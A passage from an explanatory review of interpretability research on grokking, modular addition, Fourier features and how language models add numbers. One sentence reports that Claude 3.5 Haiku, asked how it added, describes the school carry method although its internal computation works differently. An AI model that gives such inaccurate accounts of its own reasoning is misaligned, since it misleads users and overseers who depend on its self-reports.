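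The remaining disagreement is about how much detail belongs to an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their scheme to a graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. They also borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its physical parts carry that out. In their appendix, they place the approximate theorem at the first of these levels. But any two networks that add correctly agree at that level, so their agreement doesn't show whether they add in the same way.

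Researchers had a clear motive for finding a single algorithm, because Zhong's result seemed to be a counterexample to universality, the hope that understanding one network will help with others. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a conference abstract, concludes that universality is safe in this setting and that interpretability may be "less brittle than feared".

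It is more useful to judge a description by what it lets one predict. Clock and Pizza give the same answers for an intact network, but predicting which sums go wrong after a circle is removed requires knowing which of the two the network resembles. Other predictions require a finer distinction. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a study of how the training rule shapes these circuits, compares networks that add modulo 31 with the same algorithm but differ in how concentrated the computation is among their neurons. When the researchers repeatedly removed the neuron whose loss did the most damage, accuracy fell below half after 23 removals in the concentrated networks and 61 in the distributed ones. Retraining on subtraction took about 640 epochs for the concentrated networks and 1,540 for the distributed ones, which was slightly longer than training a new network from scratch.

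## Later explanations of the delay and of the waves

Nanda and colleagues worked out what training had produced, but could only speculate about why a network that already fits its training data goes on to generalise, why this happens so late, and why the network settles on waves when other weights would also give the right answers. Later researchers studied these questions, and much of their work concerns how large an output a network can produce with small weights.

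### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) turned the 2022 idea about weight decay into a testable theory. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. When a network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, both correct on the training pairs, larger logits from either circuit lower the loss, while weight decay penalises the weights that each one uses. The network can therefore produce the same logits with smaller weights by relying more on the more efficient circuit.

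According to the theory, grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The group simulated this with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training examples. Gradient descent adjusted only how much each table counted. The simulation grokked when the generalising table was more efficient and slower to learn. When that table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, test loss fell along with training loss. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough for grokking, though the group had built them in by hand.

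The theory keeps the 2022 argument that the memorising circuit needs more weight as the training set grows and the generalising circuit does not, so the two are equally efficient at some critical size.

Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers to make them purely memorising. They trained others on many pairs to make them purely generalising, and checked that over 95% of the size of these networks' logits came from the waves. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed more weight to produce a given logit, while the generalising ones needed the same amount.

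### Reversing grokking

If the theory is right, a network that has grokked should lose its ability to generalise when it continues training on fewer pairs than the critical size, because memorising that few pairs takes smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until they were perfect and then continued on a small subset. Test accuracy fell to nearly zero when the subset was smaller than a sharp threshold. The subset contained no new examples, so this differs from the common case in which a network forgets old skills while training on something new.

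The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The theory predicts this because weight decay penalises both circuits at the same rate. The finding also supports Nanda and Lieberum's view that the strength of weight decay affects only the speed of grokking, though their own results for modulus 53 still do not fit this view well.

The group also looked for "semi-grokking", a late rise to moderate accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended this way, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Varma and colleagues list semi-grokking among four confirmed predictions, but it is weaker evidence than ungrokking because their theory also allowed one circuit to dominate.

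Some of the 200 networks spent millions of epochs at middling accuracy before generalising fully. The 2022 runs on 20% of the pairs had not generalised after 40,000 epochs, but they were probably stopped too early. They used about 2,550 training pairs, more than any of the 200 networks, so they were probably above the critical size.

The theory does not explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn. It also relies on weight decay, although networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent tends towards efficient circuits even without weight decay.

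### Grokking without regularisation

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) found a counterexample to the forum post's claim that grokking requires regularisation. His network had one hidden layer, whose neurons squared their inputs instead of applying ReLU. He trained it on 49% of the table with plain gradient descent and no regularisation, and it grokked. Its weights began to grow at the onset of grokking, whereas the mainline network's weights had shrunk.

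This also confirmed Nanda's belief that grokking does not require Adam. Weight decay and adaptive optimisers made grokking faster and allowed it to happen with less data.

Gromov's choice of loss turned out to matter. He used mean squared error, which compares each logit with a target, 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so a logit that overshoots its target counts as an error. The 2022 networks used cross-entropy, a logarithmic loss. Once a network fits its training data, it can keep lowering this loss just by scaling up all its logits.

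Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, discuss another explanation, which Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues developed for shallow networks with mean squared error. In their account, a network begins with "lazy" training, mostly reweighting its initial features, and generalises only when it starts to learn new ones. Scaling the logits up lengthens the delay, and scaling them down shortens it. But Prieto and colleagues could not induce grokking this way in deeper networks, or in networks trained with cross-entropy and no regularisation. So the 2022 claim was wrong as a general rule but fairly accurate for the group's own kind of network.

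### Rounding errors that stop training

Nanda and Lieberum had traced spikes in the loss to 32-bit rounding. Prieto and colleagues found that similar rounding can prevent grokking altogether.

To compute cross-entropy, the software raises e to the power of each logit and adds the results. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. So when the right answer's logit is about 16 above every other logit, the other terms vanish from the sum. The loss on that pair is then exactly zero, and the pair stops pushing up the right answer's score. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities. Using 64 bits raises the necessary lead to about 36, which only postpones the problem. (*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this absorption from underflow, in which the small terms themselves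 round to zero.)

They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With enough data, the networks began to generalise but stopped when collapse set in, which happened sooner in 32 bits than in 64. When trained on 40% of the pairs, the networks made no progress on unseen pairs. The group then replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly, x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With this change, the networks grokked on the same 40% of the pairs, still without regularisation, and their weights grew substantially as they did.

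The logits become so large because, once a network fits its data, most of each training step just scales up the weights. This lowers the loss without changing any answer. In the output layers, the similarity between the training step and pure scaling reached 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. When the group removed the scaling part from every step, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without first overfitting. This is strong evidence that scaling causes the delay in these networks.

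On this account, weight decay helps because it counteracts the scaling. At first, scaling lowers the loss by more than it increases the weight decay penalty, so the delay lasts until the two balance. Prieto and colleagues also suggest that the 2022 networks with an L1 penalty never grokked because L1 shrinks every weight by the same amount, which may be too little for the large weights that scaling enlarges most.

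The link between collapse and the spikes is less certain. Prieto and colleagues suspect that the slingshots seen with Adam move a network away from full collapse, which would explain why slingshots can lead to grokking without weight decay. They have not established that collapse causes slingshots.

Preventing useless scaling does not explain why the rest of each step leads to a general rule, but an earlier theoretical result cited by Prieto and colleagues may help. For networks whose output scales in a regular way with their weights, gradient descent keeps increasing the right answers' lead over the wrong ones, relative to the size of the weights, even after the network fits its data. This is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency, and to the preference they suspected. The two accounts are therefore compatible. Gradient descent may favour efficient circuits even without weight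 decay, which may strengthen that preference and prevent rounding from ending its effect early.

### Weights that solve modular addition

Gromov also wrote down weights that solve modular addition, which gives a precise target for explaining why training finds waves. He used the same kind of neuron that *Probability-Signature Dynamics* later analysed for ReLU, with random shifts φ₁ and φ₂ in the two incoming waves and φ₁ + φ₂ in the outgoing one. Squaring the sum of the incoming waves produces, among other terms, cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂). Multiplying this by the weight to candidate c gives a term ½cos(w(a + b − c)), where the shifts cancel. The other terms keep a random shift and mostly cancel when summed over many neurons.

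Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured how many neurons these weights need for addition modulo 97. With squaring, 64 neurons gave 95.6% accuracy and 128 gave 99.97%. With ReLU, the same weights gave 74.8% at 128 neurons and 97.9% at 256.

In Gromov's trained networks, the output shifts were close to φ₁ + φ₂. These networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than his formula needed, because training can tune the shifts so that the unwanted terms cancel better.

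The formula extends to tasks such as a² + b², where a² and b² replace a and b inside the waves. For (a + b)² it gets only about half the answers right, because most squares have two square roots modulo a prime. Gromov had no solution for multiplication, but *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gave one for it and another for sums of many terms.

### Waves and the largest margin

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argued that networks learn waves because waves give the largest margin. The margin on a single pair is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. A network's margin is its smallest margin on any pair, after rescaling the weights to a total size of 1. By an earlier theorem, when a network minimises a regularised loss, its margin approaches the largest possible value as the regularisation becomes very weak.

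They studied networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons on the full addition table modulo a prime p. If such a network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113), then in every solution with the largest margin, each neuron uses a single frequency, the same for inputs and outputs, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Other weights can fit the whole table without this structure, but their margins are smaller.

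The proof is difficult because the margin depends on the worst pair, so one cannot judge neurons separately. Morwani and colleagues therefore start with the average margin over all pairs, with suitable weights on the wrong answers. This average is a sum of contributions from individual neurons, and the neurons that contribute most are single waves. They then combine these neurons so that every pair has the same margin. The worst pair's margin then equals the largest possible average, so no network can have a larger margin.

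To measure the size of the weights, the theorem adds up the cube of each neuron's size, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up the squared weights. Doubling all of a squaring neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight. It also multiplies the neuron's contribution to the cubic sum by eight, so concentrating the computation in a few large neurons has no advantage. The neuron's contribution to the sum of squares would rise only fourfold, so ordinary weight decay favours large neurons. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the usual training set-up, although ReLU networks that the group trained with ordinary regularisation also learned waves.

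The theorem also requires every frequency, whereas the mainline network uses five. It does fit the networks without learned embeddings that McCracken's group studied, which use all the frequencies. For other finite groups, a similar theorem yields the irreducible representations that Chughtai and colleagues had found in trained networks.

### How a neuron settles on one frequency

Morwani's theorem describes the best possible network, but not how training reaches it. He and his colleagues analysed early training in a network of squaring neurons that starts with very small weights and trains on the full table. The random starting weights contain a mixture of all the frequencies. While the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron evolves almost independently of the others.

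For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of the incoming wave and β the size of the outgoing wave. Let D be their misalignment, which is twice the incoming shift minus the outgoing shift. Their approximate rates of change are:

- α: 2pαβ cos D
- β: pα² cos D
- D: −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

The last equation pulls D towards zero, so the outgoing shift ends up at twice the incoming one. Good alignment makes the waves grow, and larger waves align and grow faster.

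A small head start can therefore grow into a large lead. Suppose two aligned waves grow at a rate equal to the square of their size, one starting at 0.010 and the other at 0.011. By time 90, they have reached 0.1 and 1.1, so the wave that started 10% larger is now eleven times as large. He and colleagues proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the best-aligned one will very probably become dominant.

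This explains which frequency a given neuron learns. Like the similar result for other groups, it supports Nanda's lottery-ticket guess but does not explain why the mainline network uses only five frequencies. In the researchers' experiments modulo 23, the 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

The analysis also gives the finished network's scores. Each neuron's contribution contains the wave for the right answer, multiplied by the square of the Pizza's distance factor:

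cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

If the neurons cover all frequencies evenly and their shifts balance out, the scores peak at a + b, with two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the true peak is at 8 and the false ones are at 6 and 10. The network still answers correctly, and larger weights make it more confident.

For ReLU, most of the evidence is experimental. He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or squaring, but fell to about 4% with x or x³, which is chance level for 23 answers. This suggests that squaring is a reasonable stand-in for ReLU. The group did prove that a single training step on a ReLU neuron mostly strengthens its main frequency, and that the step's effect on multiples of that frequency falls with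 the square of the multiple.

### Deriving the waves from the data

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that He and colleagues assume the Fourier basis, writing the weights as waves because earlier researchers had found waves in trained networks. The paper tries to derive the waves from the training data instead.

For each fixed a, it records which answer goes with each b. In the full addition table, the answer is always a places further round the dial than b, so this record acts as a shift by a places. These shifts appear in the main terms of the equations for early training. Shifting a wave changes its starting point but not its frequency, so the equations separate into one set for each frequency. The frequencies then compete and the shifts align much as in He's analysis. Weight decay sets a threshold, and a neuron shrinks towards zero if its strongest frequency grows too slowly.

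This is a more satisfying explanation of why networks learn waves, because it depends on the structure of the task. It is also a criticism of how He and colleagues chose their basis, but it doesn't make their theorems wrong, because any list of weights can be rewritten as waves without losing information.

The derivation assumes small weights and an activation function that is smooth and curved at zero, which excludes ReLU. In a small test with 50 neurons and addition modulo 7, about half the neurons settled on a frequency. In 93% of those, the simplified equations gave the same frequency as real training, but with only three possible frequencies, a random guess would be right a third of the time.

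The paper's theory also explains why, early in training, the loss on randomly labelled pairs falls faster than the loss on correctly labelled ones. At this stage, pairs that share an input and an answer reinforce each other. Randomly labelled pairs with the same a sometimes share an answer, whereas different correctly labelled pairs with the same a never do.

The researchers also tested the method on XOR, which compares the binary digits of two numbers and marks where they differ. The method predicts weights built from particular lists of +1s and −1s, and trained networks developed such weights. However, these numbers form a group under XOR, and the lists are the group's irreps, so the 2023 work on groups would have predicted the same result. An operation that doesn't form a group would be a better test.

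One prediction conflicts with Swaroop's results. Because tanh has no curvature at zero, the theory predicts that tanh networks will generalise badly, and in the paper's experiments they did. But Swaroop trained tanh networks that got 99.6% of unseen pairs right. The difference may be due to biases, which are learned constants that Swaroop's neurons add to their input and which can move tanh to a region where it curves. Since tanh curves in opposite directions on either side of zero, biases would also explain why the output shifts in those networks equal φ₁ + φ₂ only up to half a turn.

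None of the theorems covers a transformer or proves that generalisation must come late:

| Work | Derived or proved | Networks covered | Experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gromov | Explicit weights that add correctly | Wide networks of squaring neurons | Training finds similar weights |
| Morwani and colleagues | Largest margin requires single-frequency neurons | Squaring neurons, full table | ReLU networks also learn waves |
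| He and colleagues | Shifts align and one frequency wins | Squaring neurons, full table, tiny starting weights | Most ReLU results and the stages of grokking |
| *Probability-Signature Dynamics* | Early training separates by frequency | Smooth, curved activation and small weights | Weights learned for XOR |

### An algorithm present before grokking

Swaroop asked how much of the algorithm a network already contains when it has only memorised its training pairs. The main experiments used 256 ReLU neurons, addition modulo 97, 30% of the pairs for training and 15 random seeds.

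The incoming weights looked more like square waves than cosines, with most values near a high or a low level. A perfect square wave has a component at three times its main frequency that is about 0.33 as strong as the main one. In Swaroop's networks, this relative strength rose with width but reached only 0.22, so the fit is approximate.

Swaroop then built a cleaned-up copy of each network. The copy kept each neuron's main frequency and its three shifts, two incoming and one outgoing, but used ideal square waves for the incoming weights and cosines of equal size for the outgoing ones.

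| Network | Original accuracy on unseen pairs | Accuracy of cleaned-up copy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| Correct labels, on first reaching 99% training accuracy | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 30% wrong labels, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |
| 30% wrong labels, on first reaching 99% training accuracy | 0.10% | 67.6% |

The paper's headline result is the jump from 0.40% to 95.8%, in networks that had finished training on data with many wrong labels and never grokked. It shows that useful structure can survive in a network that fails to generalise. The jump from 0% to 85.2% is better evidence about grokking because it comes from networks that would later generalise. Cleaning random weights in the same way gave only about 1%, so the procedure does not supply the answers by itself.

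Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already has rather than discovering one. This is compatible with the 2022 account, in which the mainline network memorises until epoch 1,400 and only then begins to form its circuit, because the two methods measure different things. Restricted loss is computed with each wave at its actual strength, so a faint circuit barely affects it. Swaroop's procedure gives every neuron's main wave full strength and deletes everything else, so it can reveal an algorithm that is still far too weak for the network to use. When Swaroop kept the learned sizes and biases, the copies made at the memorisation stage scored only 37 to 63%, so "sharpening" includes much of the process of building a usable circuit.

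He and colleagues also saw early structure when they trained a ReLU network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. By the end of memorisation, a main frequency had begun to stand out in the neurons against noise at other frequencies. The network correctly answered unseen pairs if it had trained on the same numbers in reverse order (3 + 5 after training on 5 + 3, for example), but it failed on the other unseen pairs. Weight decay then removed much of the noise while the weights were still growing, whereas the mainline network's weights were already shrinking during circuit formation.

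Gromov reported that periodic structure had not yet formed when his networks first fitted their training data. But his measure of how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies rose slowly from the start of training. He was looking for clearly visible waves, whereas Swaroop's method finds each neuron's strongest frequency, however faint, so both observations may be correct.

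## Whether the findings carry over to language models

Nanda and Lieberum also asked in their post whether language models use waves to add. The networks that grokked modular addition learned only that task, from a table, while language models learn to predict text, which includes ordinary sums such as 36 + 59 = 95. These sums never wrap around, so there is no obvious reason for a language model to place numbers on a circle. Researchers have found waves in many language models, but they disagree about how much of the addition the waves explain.

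A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many models have one token for each whole number up to several hundred, so they can answer a small sum in one step. Researchers usually describe the waves in these models by their period. A wave with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so it has the same value at 5, 15 and 95.

### Rough size and exact remainder

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of unseen questions right. To see what each layer contributed, they applied the model's final matrix to that layer's output, which gives a score for every candidate answer.

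Between layers 20 and 30, the leading candidate was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer, and later layers narrowed it down. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the MLP in layer 45 sorted candidates by their last digit. The Fourier transform of these scores showed long waves with a broad peak around the answer, plus strong short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

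The group then removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods of roughly 10 or less) from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP layers or both. The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The kinds of error are more informative than the accuracy. Without the long waves in the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without the short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. So the model estimates the size of the answer with long waves and works out its remainders with short ones, and the second job is modular addition. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two roles by mistake.)

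The waves came from pre-training on text rather than from training on addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random starting weights, it showed no such waves and reached 94.44% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached 53.95% when trained from scratch, but 100% with all five random seeds when the group gave it number embeddings from a pre-trained model and kept them fixed.

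They also tested larger models without extra training. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were multiples of 10, as were 87% of those made by Google's PaLM-2. The group takes this as a hint that these models use waves too, but the evidence is weak because a person who forgets to carry a one is also off by exactly 10.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the whole procedure in three models not specially trained in arithmetic. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

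They propose that each model stores a number a as a helix, which combines motion along a line with motion around a circle. Their version has one line and four circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The vector for a is a fixed weighted sum of a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for each period. That makes nine terms, although the sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number.

To check that GPT-J uses this helix, they ran the model on one sum, replaced the vector for the first number with the vector for a different number, and measured how far the score of the new sum's answer rose. The score rose by up to 8.34 with the real vector and 7.21 with the nine-term helix. It rose by 6.83 with the circles without the line, and by 3.09 with a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come just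 from having nine adjustable terms.

GPT-J, which has 28 layers, then computes the sum in three steps. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the candidate answers.

Take 36 + 59. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the place for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the positions 0.36 and 0.59 add up to 0.95 of a turn. The other two circles indicate that the sum is odd and a multiple of 5. If the model scored candidates as the Clock does, with all four circles counting equally, the scores would be:

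| Period | 95 (correct) | 94 | 93 | 85 | 195 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 3.81 | 4 |

The circles with short periods easily rule out 94 and 93, which are very close to 95 on the circle with period 100. It is harder to rule out 85 and 105, which match 95 on three of the four circles. When a model that adds this way makes a mistake, it should therefore tend to be off by ten, as Zhou and colleagues observed. Because every period divides 100, 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle, and only the line separates them.

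Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm, which goes further than their evidence. They established that waves for a and b go in and waves for a + b come out, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines them. The 2022 analysis had the same gap, so it did not rule out the Pizza algorithm. The helix for a + b also explains less of Llama's behavior than of the other two models' behavior.

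Their findings also differ from Zhou's on the role of attention. In GPT-J, 20 of the 448 attention heads account for most of attention's contribution, and they mainly move the helices between positions, while the MLP layers combine them. Fine-tuning may have changed how GPT-2-XL divides the computation between attention and MLP layers, or the two models may differ regardless.

### Rules of thumb

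In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models add, subtract, multiply and divide, and found no algorithm. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, they first found a set of components that accounts for 96% of the model's performance, then examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 later layers.

Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. One fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those answers. Others respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. The problem 226 − 68 satisfies several such rules, and each adds a little to the score of 158 until it is the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They listed rule types by hand, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one.

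Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The group also found that the model failed on some problems because its neurons gave the right answer slightly less support, not because it lacked rules for them. Those problems matched more neurons on average than the ones it got right.

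Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, appears to combine rough rules with exact ones. For 36 + 59, one path works with approximate values and puts the sum near 92. A second path uses the last digits, as in a memorised table where 6 and 9 give 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Asked how it got the answer, the model writes that it added the ones and carried the 1, which is the school method and not what happens inside it.)

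The part that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in text that isn't written as a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year of publication, 1995, by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing it with the part for two numbers ending in 9 changes the prediction to 1998, which is good evidence that the model relies on it. However, these parts belong to a second, more readable network that imitates the model with an error of about 22%, so this account omits some of the model's computation.

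The "heuristics" and the helix conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that fires for even numbers, for example, follows a wave with period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to each neuron's input, while Nikankin's group sorted neurons by their output, after the neuron has suppressed low values. A smooth wave in the input can therefore produce striped output that looks like a rule. Not every rule can be explained this way, since Claude 3.5 Haiku also has parts for sums that begin with a 9, which a few waves with periods based on ten don't describe well.

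Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues expect an algorithm to work on every input. The mainline network meets that standard on all 12,769 of its input pairs. GPT-J gets a fifth of small sums wrong, so it fails the standard whether or not it uses a helix.

Longer sums raise another problem, because a model that writes from left to right has to output the first digit before it has worked out the rest. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that the models they tested look only one digit ahead for a carry. This usually works for two numbers, but it can fail on 147 + 255, where the tens digits add up to 9 and carry only because the last digits do. Chains of carries like this are harder to handle with more than two numbers, and the models fail where one digit of lookahead is not enough. The 2022 algorithm has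 no counterpart to this, because modular addition in a single step has no carries.

### Six months after August

Tasks about months or weekdays seem the most likely to lead a language model to add on a circle. Earlier studies had found that models arrange the twelve months in a circle, much as the small networks arrange their numbers. It was therefore plausible that a model finds the month six months after August by moving halfway around that circle.

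*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It handles weekdays and hours of the day the same way. The months form a circle in the model's activations at the word "August", but no such circle is visible in layer 18 at the position where the model combines the two inputs.

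The best evidence comes from moving the intermediate result between questions. When the group took it from the months question and inserted it into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. In the other direction, inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a months question made the model answer February. The model gets some months questions wrong, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of these cases, the transplanted result still gave the correct sum (30 in the October example), so the error came from converting the sum to a month.

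The transplanted 14 also sometimes came out as 114. This would be expected if the transplant carries mostly circles whose periods divide 100, since 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each of them. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for sums this small.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through 6 + 8 one circle at a time. The circle with period 2 gives 0, the one with period 5 gives 4, and the one with period 10 gives 4. The possible answers are then 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the circles with longer periods narrow these to 14. Each circle performs a small modular addition, but the moduli come from decimal notation rather than the calendar. The model is surprisingly bad at explicit questions about remainders modulo 7, 12 or 24.

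In layer 18, 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the MLP layer, perform most of this computation. Removing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that layer left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, just as neurons in the mainline network form clusters by frequency. Removing the two neurons with period 2 moved probability to neighbouring answers, from even to odd or odd to even.

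The study also partly answers the question that Kantamneni and Tegmark left open. Each of Llama's neurons computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two, instead of using ReLU. When the question is about months, days or hours, one factor varies with the starting point and the other with the number of steps in about 17 of the 28 neurons. Such a neuron can multiply a wave in a by a wave in b directly, whereas ReLU can only approximate the product. On plain addition, however, both factors in every neuron vary with both numbers, and the group did not derive the trigonometric identities from the weights.

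To steer the model to a new sum by rotating its circles, the researchers had to enlarge them to ten times their normal size, so other parts of the model presumably hold some of the answer too. They studied only one model and don't claim that others work the same way. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a follow-up on the same model, reports that light fine-tuning makes the model's decimal circles cleaner.

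### Waves that do nothing

Nanda and colleagues got their first clue from waves in the embedding. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that such waves are much weaker evidence in a language model. They found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every text-trained model they examined, including simple word embeddings from the 2010s. The same waves appeared in a count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text. People write round numbers more often than others, which is enough to produce a periodic pattern.

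So they also tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They trained several networks of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens and scored the classifier on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For the last digit, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. It did no better than chance on those of an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM had a stronger wave with period 10 than the transformer.

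Their proof includes an example of how this can happen. Suppose the embedding of a number is A times its last digit plus B times its number of tens. When B is small, numbers with the same last digit lie close together. When B is large, they spread out among the other numbers. The strength of the wave with period 10 depends only on A, so it is the same in both cases.

Fu and colleagues name the 2022 work among studies that inferred modular structure from such waves. Their warning against that inference is reasonable for language models, but it is not quite fair to Nanda's group, who did not rely on the waves alone. Every number also appears about equally often in the group's training set, so differences in frequency could not have produced the pattern.

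The paper also helps explain when ordinary addition leads to circles. The group trained transformers from scratch on sums of up to nine digits, with three digits per token. Each token of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a possible carry, and the networks learned clean remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When the answer fitted in one token, nothing in the task was modular and the embeddings had no consistent pattern. This agrees with Zhou's networks trained from scratch, which had single-token answers and no waves. In base 15, networks learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead. In base 16, which isn't a product of smaller numbers with no common factor, the classifier stayed at chance.

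### Progress measures in larger models

Restricted and excluded loss carried over to permutation groups because those tasks, like modular addition, are small tables with a known algorithm. Language modeling has no small table or known algorithm, but researchers have tried something similar with language models.

Nikankin and colleagues followed the "heuristic" neurons through the training of Pythia-6.9B, using published copies of its weights from different stages. In each copy, they kept the heuristic neurons that would still serve the same rule at the end of training and removed the other heuristic neurons. Like restricted loss, this method applies knowledge of the finished network to earlier copies. On average, the lasting neurons accounted for 79% of what all the rules contributed at each stage. When the group removed 25 neurons per layer that matched a problem, accuracy on that problem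 fell almost to zero at every stage, so they found no sign of an earlier method that the rules later replaced.

The rules built up gradually. But the analysis starts at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so it misses the period when the ability first appeared, which a progress measure would need to cover. Its checkpoints are also 10,000 steps apart, too far apart to show quick changes in single neurons, so the result doesn't test the post's conjecture that smooth learning curves are the sum of many small jumps.

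Fu and colleagues tracked the strength of the waves and the classifier's score while their transformer learned from text. Both rose smoothly, without a jump, and the group contrasts this with grokking. Neither study predicted a jump in advance.

One of Fu's smaller experiments fits the idea less well. With single-token sums of up to 999, a transformer trained with AdamW grokked under one random seed and never generalised under another. In this setting, the classifier found hardly any remainders in the embeddings, whichever seed or optimiser the group used. A measure based on decimal waves in the embedding would probably have missed the one case of real grokking. Measures based on one algorithm can't be expected to work when a network learns addition in another way.

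### The argument over toy problems

Nanda later thought the 2022 work was valuable mainly because it proved that mechanistic interpretability was possible. He had recovered, in detail, an algorithm that a network had learned in training, which nobody had put there and he had not expected. One case is enough to show this, and the later corrections about how the neurons multiply don't overturn it.

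A solved task is also useful for studying other questions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages to study how models generalise across languages. It uses the 2022 discovery as a routine check on what its networks learned. It runs the networks on all input pairs, keeps only the average and five Fourier components of the MLP layer's activity, and tests whether the networks still work. It finds that these components are both sufficient and necessary.

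Small language models can serve as test beds too. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* uses GPT-2 Small to test a newer method, the kind of readable stand-in network that revealed the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The task is choosing a greater number, for which earlier researchers had found the circuit, so the method's results can be compared with a known answer. But such answers are less complete than the account of the mainline network, so a result that differs from one of them might be right.

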